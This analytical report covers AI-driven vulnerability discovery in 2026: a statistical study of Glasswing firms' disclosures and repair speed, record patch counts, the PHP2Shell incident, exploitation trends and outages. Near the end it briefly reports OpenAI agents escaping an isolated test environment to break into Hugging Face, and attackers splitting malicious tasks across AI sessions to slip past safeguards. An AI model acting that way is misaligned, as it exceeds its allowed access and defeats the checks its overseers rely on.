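Large software companies have paid engineers and regular release schedules, so they may cope with a surge of flaws better than the volunteer-run projects that were falling behind on Anthropic's reports. In November 2026 Mosk published a statistical study of such companies that directly tests Anthropic's warning. He found that companies with access to Mythos Preview disclosed more than twice as many flaws as he would have expected without it, and took about as long as before to fix flaws reported by outsiders. This is the best evidence against the warning, but it covers only flaws that have since become public, and most of the flaws behind Anthropic's warning were still secret.

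### How the study works

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese ones. The 13 are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could take part. For each firm, he counted the vulnerabilities published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, which covers the six months before the launch and the six months starting with it.

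Counting the Glasswing firms' flaws alone would not be enough, because disclosures might have risen without Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore asked how much faster they rose at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese ones. Suppose that a Glasswing firm went from 30 published flaws a month to 72, while a Chinese firm went from 5 to 6. The first grew by a factor of 2.4 and the second by 1.2. If the Glasswing firm would otherwise have grown like the Chinese one, it would have published 36 flaws a month, so access to the model doubled its disclosures:

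2.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the model, which nobody can observe. To check this assumption, Mosk looked at the period before the Glasswing firms got early access in March and found no clear divergence between the groups. He also found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier.

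### How many more flaws the firms disclosed

Mosk's main estimate is that access to Mythos Preview raised a firm's disclosures by about 120%. For a firm that used to publish 29 flaws a month, the Glasswing average, this means about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Mosk counts a flaw as high-impact if its possible damage scores above the median for all published flaws, which is different from high or critical severity. Disclosures of complex flaws, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled. No automatic test can confirm these flaws, so the vendors were dealing with more than simple memory errors.

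The raw counts rose even more. The average Glasswing firm went from 29 published flaws a month to 116, largely because of the two biggest firms, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft went from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671. Mosk's main estimate gives a small firm's growth as much weight as a large firm's. When he used a method that gives large firms more weight, the increase came to about 210%.

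Flaws that the firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the firms learned something new from the model. Google also accounts for much of this average. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 382 Chrome Vulnerabilities*, the company itself found 358 of the flaws it fixed in Chrome 150. That release alone adds nearly 28 to the 13-firm average for a month. Reports from outsiders tripled over the same period, from 18 a month per firm to 54, a larger increase than in the flaws found by the firms' own staff. For a test of repair capacity, it doesn't matter who found a flaw, because the vendor has to fix it either way.

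Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the fall may be the continuation of an earlier trend. If the shift is real, some of the repair work has moved to companies without Mythos Preview.

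### The choice of Chinese firms

The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because they never had access to Mythos and make similar products, such as phones, routers and network equipment. But they are much smaller. Even the 27 best-known ones publish only about five flaws a month each. Five firms, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. When Mosk kept only those 27 firms, the estimated increase fell from 120% to about 90%.

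Chinese law also complicates the comparison, because vendors must report flaws to a ministry within two days and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If officials had started holding back more flaws in April, the Glasswing firms would have seemed to pull ahead for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign of this. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and the share published by independent bodies, which do not need the vendor's cooperation, hardly changed. He acknowledges that public data cannot reveal flaws that never reached a public database.

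The comparison also includes the effects of Anthropic's other models, because the Chinese firms lacked those too. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from Claude Opus 4.6, starting with its release in February, his estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. This doesn't fully separate the two models' effects, because he counts March towards Opus 4.6, when the Glasswing firms already had early access to Mythos Preview.

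Some firms also had their own tools. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini in early 2026, which found a Chrome flaw that had survived for more than 13 years. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that the number of flaws credited to Google rose from a handful per Chrome update in early April to 100 in the 5 May update. The timing of the surge fits Mythos Preview, but an improved Gemini system could also have caused it. Mosk's estimate is still about 100% when Google is excluded.

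He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 other large companies outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Against this group, the increase was only about 40%, and it was significant at the usual 5% level in just one of his two statistical tests. These companies are closer in size to the Glasswing firms and could use other American AI models, so the 40% figure may be closer to the effect of Mythos Preview alone.

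Two things weaken this comparison. Mosk had to end it in May because Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, and even against the Chinese firms the rise was smaller in the first two months than later. Also, at least one of the 26 firms Mosk counts as lacking access was already using the model, since Anthropic's May report gave Cloudflare as an example of a partner's results.

### The test of repair speed

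The doubts about the Chinese firms do not affect the bottleneck test, because Mosk compared the Glasswing vendors with other non-Chinese vendors. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme that pays researchers for flaws and reports them to vendors. He measured repair time from the day the programme told the vendor about a flaw to the day it published an advisory, which it does once a patch is out. Outsiders found these flaws, so a vendor's own use of Mythos Preview does not directly change which flaws are in the sample, but it does give the vendor's engineers more flaws to fix at the same time. If they were overloaded, they should have taken longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported.

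The sample contains 658 flaws reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. Mosk also studied the next stage, which is how soon four Linux distributions (Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE) passed on fixes for published flaws. Distributions package other people's software for their users, and their security teams did not have access to the model. This table converts his estimates into days and percentage points. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

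| Measure | Glasswing flaws before access | Estimated change relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time from report to patch | 109 days | 31 days shorter | 60 days shorter to 15 days longer |
| Patched within 90 days of the report | 28% | +13 points | −28 to +55 points |
| Linux fix within 30 days of publication | 79% | −3 points | −21 to +15 points |
| Linux fix within 90 days of publication | 83% | −4 points | −11 to +2 points |
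| Typical time to a Linux fix, if there was one | 2.6 days | 1.4 days longer | 1 day shorter to 6 days longer |

The main result, in the first row, is that Glasswing vendors seem to have become faster, if anything. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, or roughly two weeks, which would be a small delay for firms whose disclosures had more than doubled. The Linux distributions' median time to fix Glasswing flaws also stayed at one day.

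The second row is too imprecise to support any conclusion. Its standard error is 21 points, so the share of flaws patched within 90 days could have fallen from 28% to almost nothing or risen above 80%. The 13% limit also warrants some caution. Elsewhere in the study, Mosk warns that his usual standard errors may be too small because there are only 13 Glasswing firms, and he does not repeat the bottleneck test with the more careful method he used for disclosures.

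Google's account suggests how a vendor could keep up. For most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, AI agents draft several possible fixes, another agent picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and says that triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days. Few vendors have Google's resources, and these are the company's own figures, but they show that AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them.

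### Why vendors could still have a backlog

The Zero Day Initiative sample contains only flaws that vendors had fixed by the end of October. Like Anthropic's two-week average, it omits unpatched flaws, so a vendor could appear to have become faster while its backlog grew. The sample omits other vendors' slow repairs too, so comparing the two groups removes some of the error, but not if the Glasswing vendors left more flaws open than the others did.

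The test also only compares Glasswing vendors with other vendors, so Mosk would find no difference if they all slowed down by the same amount. This could easily have happened, because reports were increasing everywhere. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports a 450% rise in submissions to the Zero Day Initiative. And if researchers moved from Glasswing vendors' code to other vendors' code, as Mosk's other results suggest, the extra work may have slowed the comparison group and made the Glasswing vendors look better.

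A vendor may also deal with outsiders' reports first, since an outsider can publish the flaw if the vendor takes too long. Flaws that its own staff found with Mythos Preview don't carry that risk and could wait much longer without affecting these records. The Linux measure also misses most delays at the vendor, because vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix, and the distributions' response time is mostly counted from after the vendor has finished the repair.

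Mosk acknowledges that the flaws nobody has disclosed could be the ones held up. His estimate of 36 extra disclosures per firm comes to about 470 a month for all 13 firms:

13 × 36 = 468

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. That figure is not directly comparable with the 13 firms' 470, because it came from some 50 partners. If each partner had found the same number, the 13 firms would account for about 2,600. The 470 is also a cautious figure. The firms' raw counts rose by about 1,100 a month, although some of that increase would have happened without the model. But the 470 includes less severe flaws, which the 10,000 excludes.

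Some of the missing flaws may never get their own public record, even after they are fixed. Anthropic said in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, but Mosk's data contain no published Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April or May. Cloudflare runs many of its systems itself, so it can probably fix them without asking customers to install anything. Since July, Cisco has grouped flaws that share the same kind of weakness under one "umbrella" CVE. It scores each group by its most severe flaw and no longer issues individual advisories for most low-risk findings. The gap between 10,000 and 470 therefore does not measure the backlog.

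Vendors released many more fixes over the summer. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. This suggests that many of the flaws found in spring were being patched. But the partners kept searching, and some reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The Glasswing firms in Mosk's study published roughly 5,000 over those four months, so the vendors could have had a large backlog even if many repairs were bundled or unpublished.

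Mosk also measures the time between a vendor reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. The median for Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22, which he takes as a sign that they were publishing new discoveries and not clearing out old reports. The drop doesn't prove that they fixed flaws faster because, as he points out, a vendor may reserve the number only when the fix is ready, and by then it could have known about the flaw for months.

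He does not observe whether users installed the patches.

### Whether attackers used the additional flaws

More disclosures also give attackers more flaws to exploit, but Mosk found no evidence that attackers had exploited the additional ones. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. But relative to the 26 other large firms, the *number* of exploited flaws did not change.

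A share can fall without any fall in attacks. Suppose that vendors publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. The vendors then start publishing 3,000, and attackers ignore all the additional ones:

14 ÷ 1,000 = 1.4%

14 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.5%

The share has fallen by two-thirds, but users face the same 14 attacks. Something similar seems to have happened with the Glasswing firms. Before the launch, they published about 343 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those (1.9%) within three months. In April and May, the firms published about 675 a month. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of them, the share would fall to 1.0%. Mosk estimates that it fell somewhat further, to about 0.6%, but the difference is well within his margin of error.

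The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit rises. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that disclosures across the industry rose 36% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 10%, so the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws fell by about 19%.

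Mosk found that the share of Glasswing flaws that were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already using them on the day of publication, fell by about 70%, while their number stayed at around four a month. The flaws the firms had added were therefore mostly ones that attackers were not using. This is to be expected, because vendors often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a model that reads code finds flaws whether or not anyone is exploiting them.

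The purpose of Glasswing is to find flaws before attackers do. These results show that the firms were removing flaws attackers had not yet used, but not that attackers would have found them. If the search had deprived attackers of zero-days, the number of zero-days should have fallen. Mosk thinks it is too early to expect a fall, because attackers had largely developed the zero-days of April to September before the launch. Even a large fall would also be hard to detect with only four zero-days a month.

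His finding that attacks did not increase is less certain than it sounds. It covers only flaws published in April and May, because the other large firms may have had the model after that. He writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. They do for all attacks within two or three months of publication, but for those within one month the interval extends to an increase of about 160%. For attacks that began after publication, the kind a wave of patches might cause, the interval runs from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling.

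The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The forecasting system EPSS rated the newly disclosed flaws as no less likely to be exploited than earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to gain the most from. If so, that limit could disappear once AI does more of their work. He expects the outcome then to depend on whether defenders or attackers have the more capable models. In the months he studied, attackers did not have Mythos Preview.

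## Autumn 2026: record patch numbers, attacks and outages

By autumn 2026, AI bug-finding had spread well beyond Anthropic and its partners, and its effects were visible in public counts of flaws, patches and attacks. Those counts allow a rough check of the May warning, which implied that discoveries would keep rising and that attackers would exploit flaws before users had the patches.

### More than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities

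KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of the CVEs published in 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had predicted about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The total passed 70,000 by the end of September.

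Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but some of it came from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and filling in old records. The counts also miss many flaws. Google's researchers noted that large cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports. Nobody knows how much these errors cancel out, so the doubling is only a rough measure of how much discovery has sped up.

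Microsoft's monthly updates show when the surge began. The figures come from IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the news site BleepingComputer's counts.

| Month | Microsoft fixes, 2025 | Microsoft fixes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to May (monthly average) | 97 | 111 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
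| November | 63 | 1,235 |

The November figure includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves them out and gives 1,093. In October alone, Microsoft released more fixes than the 1,261 it released in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Other large vendors had similar increases. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier.

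These records fit the NCSC's forecast of a "patch wave" better than Anthropic's picture of slow repair. Microsoft could not have released 1,411 fixes in a month if its capacity to write patches had not grown since the spring. But the number of fixes doesn't measure how many flaws remain unpatched. One reader of Krebs on Security suggested that the October record might only mean that Microsoft had assigned more people to a backlog that would still take a long time to clear, and Microsoft has published nothing that rules this out.

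In *There's only so much code*, an analysis for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Dontje (2026) judged that larger vendors could handle the pressure for now, while open-source projects were getting flooded. Anthropic's ledger and Mosk's study of vendors are consistent with this.

### Whether the flood has peaked

On 9 November, The Register ran the headline "Linus Torvalds sees signs AI-prompted patch flood has peaked". Hendrix and Faler shortened this to say that Torvalds "thinks it has peaked". Torvalds's own wording the day before was more cautious.

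When Torvalds announced a test version of Linux 7.4, he passed on Alexei Starovoitov's claim that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Starovoitov is a maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but called it a sign that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). He told readers not to rely on it yet. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out that the announcement contained no counts.

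He therefore based his claim on what one maintainer said about one part of the kernel. The claim is also about the backlog, not the flow of patches, which is larger than ever. Torvalds had just released the largest first test version in the kernel's history, and in August he had called oversized updates the "new normal", as TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports.

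BPF is still encouraging, because there is a plausible reason it might have improved first. The kernel developer Chris Mason had been using AI to review BPF and networking changes since before the spring, and mistakes caught in review never become bug reports. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also came with a test that should stop the same mistake from returning. Anthropic's long-term optimism rests on this kind of checking before release. However, Torvalds did not offer this explanation for the improvement, and the kernel has far more people to sort through reports than most open-source projects do.

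Dontje gives a more general reason to expect a peak: most of the new flaws come from old code in widely used products, and there is a limited amount of it. In the past, the discovery of a new *class* of bug also caused a spike in reports, which levelled off once developers had worked through the existing programs. Faghani's queueing model also shows a spike that levels off. The prediction holds only if developers check new code well enough that its flaws do not replace those found in old code, and Cable's figures on the growth of AI-written code give reason to doubt that they will.

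Microsoft's monthly totals fell from October to November, but this doesn't show a lasting decline, because they also fell by a third from July to August and then more than doubled in September.

### PHP2Shell

In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet, found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. According to The Costa Rica News (2026), one researcher using AI did in a week an analysis that would normally have taken a specialist team months. The vulnerable code had been in PHP for more than ten years. Calif had earlier checked one of the wolfSSL flaws for Anthropic.

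Both flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, explains how they work in *PHP2Shell*. In one, PHP runs out of memory while preparing the data for a request, and its clean-up routine then treats the half-finished data as complete. In the other, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already freed, and a later request uses that reference. The attack depends on making a request fail at exactly the right moment, so it contains no telltale text that a firewall could look for and block.

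The finders and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, planned to keep the flaws secret until the patches were out. That plan broke down over about a day. The times in the table are in UTC and come mostly from Fastly, which drew on the foundation's review of the incident.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers circulate online, without technical details |
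| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working; it deletes the video, but copies spread |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys start to record further attempts |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix, more than six hours early |
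| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |

French public bodies, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline rather than wait for the patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Amazon and Fastly had both recorded attempts hours before the disclosure, so a later account that put the first reported attempts 19 minutes after it cannot be right for attempts in general.

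Not all of this traffic was hostile. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names, and about a third of them were labelled as defensive checks. Attackers can fake such labels, but many organisations do scan their own servers.

Amazon could not work out how somebody had learned enough to try an attack on 17 October. The details may have leaked, since several companies already knew of the flaws, or somebody may have found the flaws independently, which is the danger Anthropic cited when it shortened its disclosure deadlines. The flaws had been kept secret since August. If the finders reported them that month, a 30-day deadline would have run out by the end of September, before the first known attempt, though the patches might not have been ready.

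Despite the attempts, very few attacks seem to have worked at first. Sophos reported a break-in at a customer but withdrew the report on 22 October, after finding only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said she knew of no case in which an attacker had run code (Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, citing WIRED). OffSeq (2026) later listed confirmed attacks, including compromises of Palo Alto Networks devices. OffSeq is a weaker source than the others, but it describes a later stage, after attackers had had more time.

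Yotam Perkal, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), credited a standard protection that shuffles where a program keeps its code in memory. An attacker has to get past this to run commands reliably, which is hard to do remotely. Many of the public exploits were "vibe coded", or written by AI with little human understanding, and didn't work on real systems. VulnCheck did build an exploit that worked against several PHP versions with the protection switched on. AI had helped find the flaws and let many people attempt attacks within hours, but a working attack still took skill, so the shortage of experts that Chlipala thought had protected most software had not quite disappeared.

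### Why few flaws are attacked, and those few quickly

PHP2Shell looks like what Anthropic had warned about, but the aggregate data are much less alarming. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of disclosed flaws, and Talos pointed out the gap between discovery and exploitation in two October articles. Dontje reported that attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws covered by Microsoft's September update. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 complained that company boards confuse the real explosion in discovery with one in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized".

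Both can be true because the 1.4% is the chance that anyone attacks a given flaw at all, while the speed figures cover only flaws that were attacked. According to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), Rapid7 followed 43 newly exploited high- and critical-severity flaws between July and September. The attacks began three days after disclosure on average, and 71% began within a week.

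As a rough illustration, suppose that a large company's software has 5,000 newly disclosed flaws, and that both figures apply to them:

5,000 × 1.4% = 70 flaws attacked

70 × 71% ≈ 50 flaws attacked within a week

The company could safely ignore 4,930 of the flaws but has less than a week to patch about 50, and it does not know in advance which ones are urgent. A count of flaws also gives a flaw in an obscure plug-in as much weight as one in PHP. PHP2Shell affected a large part of the web but adds only two flaws to a total of 100,000.

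The 1.4% is less comforting than it appears, because if the share stays level while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), so it has fallen, but more slowly than disclosures have grown. The table compares several counts.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
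|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: flaws newly known to be exploited | 884 in the year | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Google: exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) |
| Google: zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (January to August) |
| VulnCheck: exploited within 31 days of publication, first half | 194 | About 200 |

The figure of 1,363 comes from Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), and is already 54% above the total for 2025 with six weeks of the year to go. Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) reports that CISA's smaller catalogue also grew, by 37% year on year up to the end of September. He found this less dramatic than it sounds, because the catalogue had also grown by 30% the year before.

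Much of the increase seems to have come after June. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the later total was counted the same way, another 868 followed in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. Part of the rise could reflect better detection or a batch of old attacks that came to light late. Even so, the most reassuring statistics are out of date, because they cover only the first half of the year. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) still reported that CISA's catalogue showed no rise in exploited flaws.

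The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard of attack data, does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to danger than the share, as with Mosk's results for the Glasswing firms.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google attributed this year's growth to rapid attacks on dangerous, already published flaws and not to "a flood of new zero-days". Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee thought that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patch with the old version than to look for unknown flaws. Xiao and colleagues had tested this technique on Firefox and Windows. About a third of this year's additions to CISA's catalogue are flaws from 2025 or earlier, which Rosendahl takes as a sign of slow patching.

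So the growth in attacks supports Anthropic's premises that exploits are easy to write and patches are installed slowly, more than it supports the worry about a backlog of secret flaws. Zero-days rose by only three a month. That might change, and a stolen or rediscovered flaw could go unnoticed for a long time, but public data up to November show little sign of attackers exploiting the flaws Anthropic's partners were still waiting to fix.

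VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Rapid7's average was far shorter, at three days, but Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws, while VulnCheck includes all kinds of exploited flaws, some of which attackers pick up long after publication. Although attacks on published flaws were getting faster, the share of VulnCheck's exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication dropped from 29% to 23% over a similar period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

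The Zero Day Clock estimates that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and projects that it will fall to a minute in 2027, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. The drop from a week to a day is sevenfold. Another sevenfold drop would bring the average to about three and a half hours, while a drop to a minute would be 1,440-fold. PHP2Shell shows that attempts can begin at once when a flaw is famous and its details have leaked, but the average exploited flaw would follow that pattern only if the acceleration became much sharper than it has been so far.

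### Outages and faulty updates

Within about a week in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple. Hendrix and Faler, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that the outages suggested the rush to patch was itself breaking things.

The evidence that security patches caused the outages is thin. International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that the outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan and Apple came from internal problems, not hackers, but an internal problem could be a bad patch, a failed disk or a mistyped setting. Neither account quotes an affected organisation blaming a security patch. The link to patching comes from outsiders. Nikesh Arora, the head of Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes" were partly behind recent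 outages. He may well have heard this from customers, but he sells security products, and his phrase includes changes unrelated to patches. Ben Emons, of the research firm FedWatch Advisors, argued only in general terms that every patch could break something.

Emons's argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose that one security fix in 10,000 causes a serious fault, and that faults occur independently. A month with 100 fixes then has about a 1% chance of at least one such fault, and a month with 1,400 fixes has about a 13% chance. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that Microsoft tests each fix as thoroughly as before. With so many more fixes, it might test each one less.

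There is firmer evidence of smaller failures. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws in latest Windows 11* says that Microsoft issued an emergency patch in September to fix what that month's updates had broken. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026) reports that Microsoft acknowledged in its November notes that its October update had stopped some people from adding office printers, and that a recent security update could disable certain USB audio devices. These failures are nuisances, not disasters, but they are why companies test updates first, and each one makes administrators a little slower to install the next patch. The surge in patches is expensive even for a bank that installs them all safely. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with patches for flaws that Mythos had found.

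### Measuring time to mitigation

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, thinks that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". At a conference in Dublin on 11 November, he advised them to stop measuring their average time to patch and instead measure their average time to mitigate, or how long they take to limit the harm from an attack. He said they should assume that somebody will exploit a flaw and prepare for what happens next.

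His best example is a September attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents acted on their own after the break-in. According to Symantec's reading of the institute's own assessment, defenders detected the attack after 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to begin their response and another nine to contain it. Faster patching would not have shortened the 19-hour delay, which would also not show up in a measure of patching speed.

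O'Brien's list of preparations includes blocking suspicious behaviour, allowing only approved programs to run, and giving every AI agent as few permissions as possible. Like the controls Anthropic recommended in May, these measures work before anybody knows about a flaw.

In the autumn, VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. One of them lets an attacker take complete control of the device with a single request. The first attempt to exploit the flaws came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so owners can only take it off the public internet and plan to replace it. French investigators found controllers of this family among the equipment compromised when attackers sabotaged the fridges of some 700 French supermarkets.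 France attributes the sabotage to an Iranian military unit, and VulnCheck says the attempts it recorded were unrelated to the sabotage.

Two days after the PHP2Shell patches, PHP's developers disclosed another, less likely route to the same kind of attack and told affected users to switch off one setting until the next regular release. A company that switched it off immediately would score well on O'Brien's measure, but a measure of patching would not yet count it.

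The proposal's weakness is that "mitigated" is harder to define than "patched". One team might count a flaw as mitigated when it changes a firewall rule, another only after confirming that the rule works. PHP2Shell was hard to mitigate because there was no attack text to filter out, and some organisations found no better option than shutting down their websites. A team could also report excellent mitigation times while its list of unpatched machines grew. Symantec, like most companies offering advice in this field, also sells the kind of product it recommends. Using O'Brien's measure alongside the old one seems better than replacing the old one with it. Goettl, a manager at the software company Ivanti, proposed a similar combination in Krebs on Security. About four in ten of this year's exploited flaws are in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where continuous patching can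 close them quickly. For the rest, he recommended managing exposure alongside patching.

### How far comparable models have spread

Anthropic assumed in its May warning that others would soon have models like Mythos Preview, and rival companies were the first to get them. By the end of July, OpenAI had comparable tools, and Microsoft had released a security model called MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to Business Standard. Microsoft also used an internal system, MDASH, which has several models search its code and removes false alarms before engineers see the results. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one July update to Chrome.

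These companies mainly used the tools on their own software. Attackers' use of AI is harder to observe. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked from July to September described AI as a working part of the operation, and people still chose the targets. The 8% may be too low, because investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. Some attackers split a malicious task across several AI sessions so that no single request would trigger the safeguards.

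An accident gave stronger evidence of what the models can do than the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, because it involved a real company. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test that was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. The models were running without their usual safeguards. The break-in took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

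Safeguards matter less once anyone can download a capable model. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, close to Stamos's guess in April. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so a gap of that size would put an open-weight equivalent in October or early November, near the start of the period that Cheng and colleagues had forecast, November 2026 to May 2027. It could take longer, since Epoch AI had also found Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend.

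The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce the risk by removing cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike a filter on a website, this protection is part of every copy of the model. But a skilled user can train a downloaded copy further and restore some of what Moonshot removed.

Anthropic used other means to control its own models. Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June, routes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and the company reserved the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5 for vetted users. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause keeps Anthropic's next model from attackers, but they can still use any open-weight models they have already downloaded.
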